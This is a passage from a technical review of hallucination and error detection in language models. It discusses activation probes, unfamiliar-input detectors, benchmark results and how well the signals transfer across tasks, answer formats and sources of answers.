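Nobody has the ideal version's activations either, so the researchers guess which differences matter. The three features they choose are reliance on the passage instead of memory, comprehension of the passage, and honesty. To find the first, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with an instruction to look at the context and once with an instruction to use its own knowledge, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They repeat this over many questions and use the strongest common direction among the differences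 to represent reliance on the passage. For comprehension, they compare the original passage with one that has the right answer added, and for honesty, they compare "be honest" with "be a liar". The final score is a weighted sum of the activations along the three directions, with the weights fitted to 256 labelled answers.

The bound doesn't carry over to this score. It concerns the whole difference between two sets of activations, and leaving out all but three features could leave out most of the difference. In practice the method is a probe with three carefully chosen inputs, so the case for it rests on the experiments. These are prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than withholding at random:

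| Signal | Qasper (scientific papers) | HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | NarrativeQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.620 | 0.577 | 0.567 |
| Comprehension | 0.596 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| Reliance on the passage | 0.436 | 0.388 | −0.169 |
| All three combined | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.597 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.427 | 0.476 | 0.519 |
| MiniCheck | 0.485 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

The combined score beat semantic entropy on all three datasets. Replacing the chosen directions with three random ones gave much worse results (0.345, 0.295 and 0.174), so the choice of features matters. But reliance on the passage, the feature one would most expect to track support, reversed on stories. The best single feature also varied across models and datasets, which Bakman and colleagues attribute to the small number of labelled examples. With Mistral 7B on stories, the combined score reached only 0.385, while semantic entropy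 reached 0.544. The researchers suspect this is because some stories were too long for the model.

The labels limit what these results can show about support. Another language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The reference answers in these datasets generally come from the supplied text, so the true answers and the supported answers are nearly the same, and a signal that scores well could be tracking either truth or support.

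In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe directly to predict whether a source supports a response. Their labels come from RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked every stretch of text that the source didn't support. A response counts as unsupported if it contains at least one such stretch. The probe uses activations from a second model, the observer, rather than from the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the source, the question and the finished response without generating any text. Its middle-layer activations are averaged over the response and passed to a simple classifier. This method measures whether the source supports a response, not how uncertain the model that wrote it was.

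The probes were trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700 others. They separated unsupported responses from supported ones with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one prompt for this, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Longer responses have more room for an unsupported detail, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. Much of a probe's success might therefore come from length. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses only with others of similar length. The best probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

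Pooling the tasks had a larger effect. The share of unsupported responses ranged from 18 to 64% across the three tasks (answering questions, summarising and turning data into text), so a probe can raise its pooled AUROC just by detecting the task, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard task. Averaging the AUROC over the tasks lowered it from 0.894 to 0.859. Neither control removes the main result, but the researchers note that other features correlated with support might still contribute.

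The differences in base rate also affect the threshold. Only about 10% of responses from the two GPT models in the test were unsupported, and the usual cutoff of 0.5 worked poorly for these models. F1, which combines the share of unsupported responses caught with the share of alarms that were right, was about 0.40 for them, compared with 0.763 overall. Their AUROCs were still 0.811 and 0.824, so a new threshold might recover part of the loss.

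Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on whether answers to questions were correct, with no source supplied, and tested them on support. These probes had AUROCs of only 0.642 to 0.723, despite having 6 to 28 times as many training examples as the support-trained probes. This is close to a direct test of moving a signal from memory to documents, but the correctness-trained probes also used different layers, less precise observer weights and no compression of the activations. Compared with support-trained probes that also lacked compression, the gap in AUROC shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.21 across all four observers. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gap is due to the labels and how much to the missing source text.

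## Comparisons of unfamiliar-input detection with error detection

Researchers have built many detectors of unfamiliar inputs, mostly for image classifiers, and often present them as a way to catch errors. If models mostly failed on unfamiliar inputs and succeeded on familiar ones, one detector could identify both unfamiliar inputs and errors. Several studies have checked this by testing the same scores on both tasks.

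### How the detectors work

The simplest detector takes the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label and flags the input if this maximum is low. The same number is also the standard confidence score for catching errors. The energy score is similar, but it uses the raw score $a_v$ for each label $v$ instead of the probabilities:

$$E=-\log\sum_v e^{a_v}.$$

Subtracting 10 from every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 10. Energy can therefore flag an input that fits none of the labels well, even if one label scores far higher than the rest.

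Other detectors measure distance between activations. The most common measure is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance,

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $z$ is the activations for the new input, $\mu$ is their average over the training data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. A deviation counts for more if the training data rarely vary in that direction. Being 5 units from the average adds 1 to the distance if the standard deviation is 5, but 25 if it is 1 (assuming the features are uncorrelated). Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance to one of the closest training examples instead.

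Density detectors estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution and flag improbable ones. If the estimate is a single normal distribution over activations, this gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. But low density doesn't show where an input came from, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In an example based on theirs, inputs are normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for training inputs and 2 for inputs from a new source. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the training distribution, but 2 is about 7 times as likely under the new source as under the training distribution, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the training distribution. A detector fitted only to training inputs gives both values the same score because it has no information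 about the new source.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

The trivia-tuned system from earlier can be right or wrong on either kind of input:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" | Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it answers "Texas" instead of "Idaho" |
| Unfamiliar input | Given a nurse's note in ward shorthand, it reports the potassium level correctly | Given the same note, it reports the sodium level as the potassium level |

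Suppose a system answers 720 of 800 familiar questions correctly and 120 of 200 unfamiliar ones. If it used a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to withhold all 200 unfamiliar answers, accuracy on the answers it released would rise from 84% to 90%. But it would withhold 120 right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones, and it would still release the 80 wrong answers to familiar questions. As an error detector, the same detector has an AUROC of only 0.68. The AUROC would be 0.5 if the system were equally accurate on both kinds of question, and below 0.5 if it were more accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

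### Tests on image classifiers

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises the usual tests of unfamiliar-input detectors because they don't account for whether the classifier was right. In its example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data, but it can't correctly label a picture of a house number. The usual tests reward a detector for rejecting both images, and for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

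They compared confidence scores from four research fields on six image datasets. Their measure is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. These are the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Test images | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Familiar classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
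| New subtypes of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did worse in the first three rows, where the classifier can still be right about any image. The same was true on all six datasets. Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests with new classes, where every answer about a new image is wrong by definition. Those tests also left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the images it got wrong were exactly the unfamiliar ones.

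Rounding may have made other comparisons unfair to the highest probability. At the usual 32-bit precision, many probabilities close to 1 round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the highest probability's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Mahalanobis distance was the best at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones, but it couldn't separate the classifier's errors from its successes on clean images. It was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, a measure of ambiguity. Its advantage in detecting corruption depended on the researchers having fitted it to corruptions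 of the same severity as those in the test, and disappeared at the next severity level.

They also measured how much epistemic and aleatoric scores overlap. When formulas split one estimate into these two parts, the parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15, so these two separately built scores achieved the separation that the formulas were meant to provide.

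An error signal can still work on unfamiliar inputs. As image corruptions became more severe, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but most scores ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this ranking got worse as accuracy fell. The order of the methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of the 13 tasks.

Li and colleagues found that these detectors often fail even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. In a test with 14 ImageNet models, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. For scores based on the classifier's output, such as energy and highest probability,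 these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

The opposite mistake occurred on familiar photographs that contain several labelled objects. As in the desert-animal question, more than one answer was correct, and the classifiers were uncertain which label to choose. Output-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

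The usual remedies helped only in part. Detection improved slowly with model size. Training on examples of unfamiliar images helped with most kinds of new class, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. More training data can even weaken a detector based on epistemic uncertainty, because it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters while new kinds of input remain possible. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network and found that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better detector.

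A model can still be correct on an unfamiliar input that a detector misses. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds on its scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted over 95% of examples from another dataset for the same task. This is a failure of detection, but an abstention system should accept those examples if the model judges them correctly.

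### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested both unfamiliar-input detection and error detection on generated text. They trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, stories from Reddit, and chat conversations. Their main detector, relative Mahalanobis distance, is an input's distance from the BBC articles minus its distance from general web text. A second version does the same for the generated summary.

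People rated 100 summaries from each source. The researchers compared the scores with these ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random scores would average zero.

| | Perplexity | Distance of the input | Distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting unfamiliar sources (AUROC)** | | | |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
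| Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Chats | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| **Predicting quality (rank correlation)** | | | |
| BBC | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 |
| Reddit | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| Chats | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 |

Input distance recognised chats almost perfectly, but it was little or no help in ranking the summaries within any one source. (With 100 summaries, a correlation below about 0.13 could be chance.) Its correlation of 0.336 on the pooled data comes mostly from differences between sources, whose average quality out of 1 was 0.70 for the BBC, 0.62 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for chats. The score identifies the source, much like the signal that only distinguished an easy task from a hard one.

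Perplexity showed the opposite pattern. It was a reasonable guide to quality on BBC articles but close to useless on chats. It was also lower on average for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, although people rated the CNN and Daily Mail summaries lower. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Summary distance did better than input distance, especially on unfamiliar sources. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look unlike the human-written summaries used for training. An unfamiliar answer may therefore be better evidence of an error than an unfamiliar question. Summing the percentile ranks of perplexity and summary distance raised the pooled correlation to 0.415.

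Their English-French translation model handled some unfamiliar inputs well. Legal texts came from a different collection from the training data, but their translations had the highest quality score of any test set, 0.781 compared with 0.674 for familiar text. The detector tended to rate the legal texts as more familiar than the familiar text itself, probably because they shared much of its vocabulary. The detector distinguished one set of news articles from the familiar text more successfully (AUROC 0.798), yet the translations of those articles scored 0.731. BLEU, an older quality measure, put that set slightly below the familiar text, so the safest conclusion is that quality was about the same.

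### Large language models

Ren and colleagues could define unfamiliarity clearly because each model had a known, fairly narrow training set. General-purpose language models are trained on huge and often secret collections of text, so later studies had to choose what to measure distance from.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty signals in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They fitted the distance scores among them to 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, then tested all the signals on held-out examples from the same datasets. The tasks included short factual questions, questions to be answered from documents and questions about things that don't exist. Across the 12 combinations of three language models and four datasets, Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst signals in 10, and a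 third distance score was among the five worst in 7.

The researchers suggest that a model's wrong answers needn't have unusual activations, since they come from the same model as its right ones. The test examples also resembled those used for fitting, so unfamiliarity hardly varied. The result agrees with Jaeger and colleagues' finding on familiar images, but it doesn't show how well the scores would work on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, are several generations old.

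The best evidence for using such detectors to catch errors comes from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They treat each step of writing as a classification problem in which every token is a label, then adapt two detectors from image classification. A language model's final layer has a vector of weights $w_v$ for each token and usually computes its raw score as $w_v\cdot z$, where $z$ is the activations. One detector measures how closely $z$ points towards the weights of the top-scoring token. The other measures how far $z$ would have to move before a different token $c$ overtook the top token $\hat c$:

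$$\frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|}.$$

The method divides this distance by the length of $z$, then averages the result over the alternative tokens and the steps of the answer. It treats a short distance as a sign of uncertainty. Neither detector needs training or repeated samples.

These are the AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA):

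| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| | Distance to other tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| | Distance to other tokens | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Perplexity | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0.539 |
| | Distance to other tokens | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.654 |

The distance score beat perplexity in all nine comparisons. On the two smaller models it also beat semantic entropy, although semantic entropy used only three samples per question. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

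This is good evidence that the scores help to catch reasoning errors. It doesn't show that the errors happened on unfamiliar inputs, because the labels recorded only whether each answer was right. The formula suggests a simpler explanation: its numerator is the gap between two tokens' raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the distance is a rescaled measure of how much more probable one token is than the other. Image classifiers also have low confidence on many unfamiliar images, so a measure of confidence can detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs even if the two have nothing else in common.

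One result fits this explanation. The detector based on the top token's weights normally needs the average activations over the training data. Liu and colleagues replaced this average with a point calculated from the final layer alone, which is zero for Llama 3.2 3B. When they used the average over CSQA's training questions instead, AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628. Information about familiar data made the score worse, though the average from one small dataset may be a poor substitute for the average over the model's real training data. A better test would use right answers to unfamiliar questions and wrong answers to familiar ones, because the two kinds of detector should disagree on them.

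### Costs for an abstention system

A system that treats unfamiliar inputs as errors withholds many correct answers. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared detectors on corrupted images, the corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy by 27%, so it was still right about more than half of the images. A system that used a perfect corruption detector to decide which answers to withhold would have withheld all of those correct answers.

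If a system ignores unfamiliarity, a confidence threshold that catches most errors on familiar questions can let through many confident errors on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the system with 800 familiar and 200 unfamiliar questions uses a threshold that releases 90% of right answers to each kind of question. It also releases 20% of wrong answers to familiar questions and 70% of wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. Accuracy among released answers is then 98% for familiar questions and 66% for unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar questions account for 56 of the 72 released errors, though they are only a fifth of all questions. Accuracy across all released answers is 91%, so an audit of the pooled results might miss the problem.

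One solution is to use two thresholds, one for familiarity and one for confidence. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* on mixtures of familiar images and images from new classes, counting every accepted image from a new class as an error. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and very different new images, such as digits and textures, using only confidence (the classifier's highest probability) gave an average error rate of 36.8%. Using only Gram, an unfamiliarity detector, gave 54.9%, while using both gave 31.3%. When the new classes resembled the familiar ones, adding Gram reduced the error rate only from 20.3% to 20.1%.

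These figures are optimistic because the method picks the best pair of thresholds on the test images, so a second score can't make the result worse. In a more realistic test, the researchers chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then switched to handwritten digits. They measured success by F1, which is higher when a system accepts the images it classifies correctly and rejects the rest. Combining confidence with another unfamiliarity detector scored 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the detector alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the combination would have scored 31.9. Setting the thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image therefore lowered the combination's score by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points it gained over confidence alone.

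## Transfer tests: signals trained on one task and tried on another

A probe learns its weights from labelled answers to one set of questions, so a new task can undermine the probe itself as well as the threshold. To measure the damage, researchers train one probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on every dataset. The AUROCs form a table like this invented one:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biology | Tested on maths |
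|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Maths | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The diagonal shows how well each probe works on new questions from its own dataset. Comparing numbers within a column shows how much performance is lost by using a probe trained on a different dataset, because all the probes in a column are tested on the same answers. On biology, the trivia probe scores 0.65 and the biology probe 0.75, a loss of 0.10. Comparing along the trivia probe's row instead gives a drop of 0.15, but part of that drop occurs because errors in biology are harder to detect, even for a probe trained on them.

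The maths probe's score of 0.45 on trivia could easily be chance rather than a reversal if the test has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With a test that size, a useless probe will score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time.

### Probes trained on seven datasets

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports such a table for seven datasets. Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA contain general factual questions, SQuAD has questions about a passage, and BioASQ has biology questions. The other two, SVAMP and GSM8K, contain maths word problems. SVAMP needs only simple arithmetic, and GSM8K is harder. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini.

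Each model answered the questions, and another language model marked the answers against a key. The researchers recorded the model's activations $h$ at the end of each answer and fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $\theta$ has one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and confidence rises as $h$ moves along it.

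Probes transferred well among the three sets of factual questions. In most other cases, they performed substantially worse on the new dataset, and they transferred poorly between the biology or maths datasets and the others. The pattern was similar in all three models, at two layers, and for probes using either the last token or the one before it.

A team that trains a probe on TriviaQA and checks it on Natural Questions can get a good result without learning much about how the probe would do on maths. It is less clear what the team would learn about tasks that involve reading documents, because the paper describes TriviaQA both as a factual-recall task and as reading comprehension with a passage. If the models did see passages, the transfer between TriviaQA and Natural Questions was more impressive than transfer between two sets of recall questions.

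### What the directions reveal

Azizian and colleagues then compared the directions of probes for different tasks, using the cosine between their weights (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). The cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Across pairs of tasks, this similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer ($0.59^2\approx0.35$). The reported p-value of 0.00004 depends on treating the 42 transfers between datasets as independent, although they involve only seven probes.

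The paper uses the term "nearly orthogonal" loosely for these directions. The main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore indicate that two directions have a good deal in common.

Two probes can also have a low cosine and still use the same information. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while another puts all its weight on the second. The cosine between the probes is zero, but they agree on the score of every answer.

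This matters even more for the paper's sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Sparse probes worked as well as ordinary ones on their own tasks, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the activations they used. Pairs that transferred well shared more than 30%. The penalty tends to keep one activation from a correlated group and drop the others, sometimes almost arbitrarily, so two probes can use different activations and still carry much the same information.

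Azizian and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They used labels from the target task to find the best weighted combination of the six directions learned on other tasks. If those directions had contained the information needed for the target task, the combination could have matched a probe trained on that task, whatever the cosines were, but it performed worse.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) reports a similar pattern across 16 datasets, which also covered common sense, school science, programming and questions that require a list. The probes used activations from before the model answered. Most worked on the dataset they were trained on but were close to random on others, and most pairs of probe directions had cosines near zero. The exceptions were three sets of maths problems and some sets of factual questions. Within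 each of these groups, a probe trained on another dataset sometimes did as well as or better than the dataset's own.

They conclude that models have several types of uncertainty. The near-random transfer is better evidence for this than the cosines are, for the reason just given. They measure transfer by accuracy, which is harder to interpret than AUROC. Their baseline of 0.5 is right only if correct and wrong answers are equally common. If a model gets 80% of questions wrong, a probe that always predicts an error is 80% accurate.

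### Training on several tasks at once

A probe trained on many tasks might learn what their errors have in common. To test this, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tried it on the seventh. Performance fell substantially whichever dataset was left out, even for Natural Questions, where the training data included both other sets of factual questions. A more flexible design, which used a gate to choose among 16 small networks, did no better than the simple probe. Even when the researchers chose this design's settings using results on the target dataset, it did worse than a probe trained on that dataset.

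Mixed training worked when the mixture included the target task. A single probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. A team that knows which tasks its users will bring can therefore train one probe for all of them, if it has labels from each.

For tasks without labels, the researchers tried to limit the harm with conformal prediction. They wanted at most 30% of wrong answers on the new task to pass the threshold, so they chose it using answers to the other six tasks. A stricter version also allows for differences between tasks. These are the results, averaged over target tasks:

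| Threshold | Wrong answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed, 80th percentile | Right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average, but its 80th percentile was 47%, so some tasks far exceeded the limit. This can happen when a new task breaks exchangeability.

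The multi-task threshold kept the error rate down, but at the expense of answering far fewer questions. If a model is right 60% of the time, these averages imply that the system answers about 18% of questions with 80% accuracy, whereas the default threshold would answer about 45% with 70% accuracy. Ranking was weak in both cases, with the earlier formula $(1+t-f)/2$ giving an average AUROC of 0.59 for the default threshold and 0.58 for the multi-task one.

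### Features that survive a new answer format

Full activations may be the wrong input for a probe that will be used on new tasks. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input, from raw activations and attention patterns to single numbers such as entropy. They used seven datasets with three answer formats: short answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA), and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

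On new questions from the training dataset, probes on raw inputs did better than probes on more compressed ones. Averaged over five models, a probe on mean activations had an AUROC of 0.828, and one on the lookback ratio, which measures how attention divides between the prompt and the answer so far, had 0.824. A probe on internal variance had 0.756. Internal variance consists of just three numbers: how much the activations' directions differ across layers, how widely the activations spread, and the average entropy of the next token.

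The ranking changed when the probes moved. These are AUROCs for one model, Qwen 3 8B:

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same answer format | New answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Mean activations | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| Entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

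The lookback ratio was the best of the 19 signals on a new dataset with the same format but close to useless on a new format. Someone who trained this probe on TriviaQA and tested it only on SciQ would have good reason to trust it. Internal variance lost almost no performance, perhaps because a probe with only a few adjustable weights can learn little that is specific to one dataset. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, which fits this explanation.

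Four of the 19 inputs, including entropy and Mahalanobis distance, fell below 0.5 on new formats. A linear probe on a single number can learn little more than a cutoff and whether high values indicate correct answers or errors. If high entropy indicates errors on the new task with an AUROC of 0.6, a probe that learned the opposite rule elsewhere will score 0.4 there. Entropy's average of 0.421 therefore means that the learned rule is often backwards on new formats, not that entropy contains no information.

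The same instability can produce gains that look like successful transfer. Averaged over the five models, the measure of how widely activations spread scored 0.661 on new formats and 0.529 on its own datasets. Srey and colleagues warn against attributing this gain to the transfer itself. The probe learned the direction unreliably on some datasets, and a direction learned elsewhere happened to suit the test better.

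The results with Gemma 3 12B support the general pattern, since raw inputs again lost much of their advantage on new formats. But the ranking of the individual inputs changed substantially, so internal variance isn't a safe choice for every model. Internal variance also comes from the researchers' own earlier work, and the transfer tests used a single training run.

### From short answers to long texts

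Srey and colleagues also tried their probes on a much larger change of task. They trained probes on all seven datasets together, then had three models write texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Another model split the texts into single factual claims, and the probes had to separate true claims from false ones. For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on 256 claims from a set of biographies. These are average AUROCs over the eight kinds of text that neither group of probes had seen:

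| Signal | Training data | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variance | seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Lookback ratio | seven datasets | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Activations at the last token | seven datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Activations at the last token | biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Entropy | none | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
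| Semantic entropy | none | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The probes on internal variance remained somewhat useful even though they were trained without any labels from long texts. For two of the three models, they also did better than activation probes trained on biographies. For Qwen, the biography probe had an AUROC of 0.782 on new claims from its own set, but 0.563 on claims about books and 0.573 on claims about events. Training on one kind of long text therefore did not guarantee transfer to another.

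But plain entropy, which needs no training, did as well as internal variance on Qwen and Llama and slightly better on Gemma. Entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, so most of the trained probe's success here may come from entropy. The researchers recommend that a team with no labels start with such probes and improve them as labels arrive. These results suggest that the team could start with entropy instead.

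### Detectors that learned to recognise the task

A failure to transfer sometimes shows that a detector never worked as claimed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined ReDeEP, which was then among the best detectors of unsupported text on the human-annotated RAGTruth collection. ReDeEP combines a measure of how much a model attends to the source with a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge changes the next token.

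With Llama 2 7B, the detector's AUROC was 0.732 on the whole collection, but 0.636 for answering questions, 0.577 for summarising and 0.395 for turning data into text. The pooled score made the detector look good, although it was weak on the first two tasks and worse than chance on the third.

In the test data, 82% of data-to-text responses contained something unsupported, compared with about a third of responses from the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 54% of unsupported responses and wrongly flags 12% of supported ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.712, almost the same as ReDeEP's. Data-to-text prompts contain a block of JSON data, and a probe could recognise these prompts perfectly from the model's activations, so a trained detector could learn the same rule.

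The researchers then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model also answers from a passage. AUROCs on the whole set ranged from 0.485 to 0.552. A logistic probe fell from 0.795 on the whole of RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD. ReDeEP has no weights to train, but its settings also transferred poorly. With Llama 3 8B on a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

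These results don't rule out that a probe for support could transfer. The logistic probe had scored only 0.64 to 0.69 on individual RAGTruth tasks, so it was already weak before transfer. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged activations over the whole response and reached a mean score of 0.859 on the same three tasks, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues used activations at the last token. The labels also differ: annotators looked for unsupported text in RAGTruth, while a language model compared the SQuAD answers with an answer key.

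### A change in who wrote the answer

A probe can fail when the answers come from a different source, even if the questions and the model stay the same. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) mainly uses paired examples, in which the dataset supplies both a factual response and a false one, and the model only reads them. Probes on the model's activations separated factual from false responses with an average AUROC of 0.952 over three models and three datasets.

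Most of the probes' ability to distinguish factual from false responses came from one direction, which runs from the average activations for factual responses to the average for false ones. Projecting onto this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduced the probes to chance. But the direction differed between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12.

In a small follow-up, the researchers applied the direction they had found from supplied TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen 2.5 7B had generated itself. A probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied answers, but the direction scored 0.477 on the generated ones, which is within the range expected by chance for that many answers. The best direction for generated answers was nearly perpendicular to the one for supplied answers (cosine −0.095).

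A possible reason is that a model has usually given a high probability to the words of a false answer it wrote itself, but may give a low probability to a falsehood written by someone else. Whatever the reason, a high score on supplied answers is poor evidence that a probe will detect a model's own errors.

### The case for a shared signal

Other studies have found that signals do transfer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that they worked on a subject left out of training. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that a model represents truth in a subspace of only a few dimensions, which would explain how one probe could work on many subjects.

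Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) added negations to Azaria and Mitchell's setup, and the probes' accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to a review by Azizian and colleagues. A probe that had learned to detect "this statement is true and contains no negation" would behave this way. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that training on statements together with their negations helped, though performance on unfamiliar datasets could still have been better.

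Studies of generated answers have found mixed results on transfer. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained probes on varied question-answering datasets and found that probes trained on one did not generalise to the others. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found transfer between similar reasoning datasets but not between different kinds of reasoning. Srey and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which probes trained on long texts also worked on long texts about other people or subjects. Lee and colleagues cite DRIFT, a 2026 method whose developers report good results across datasets of generated answers.

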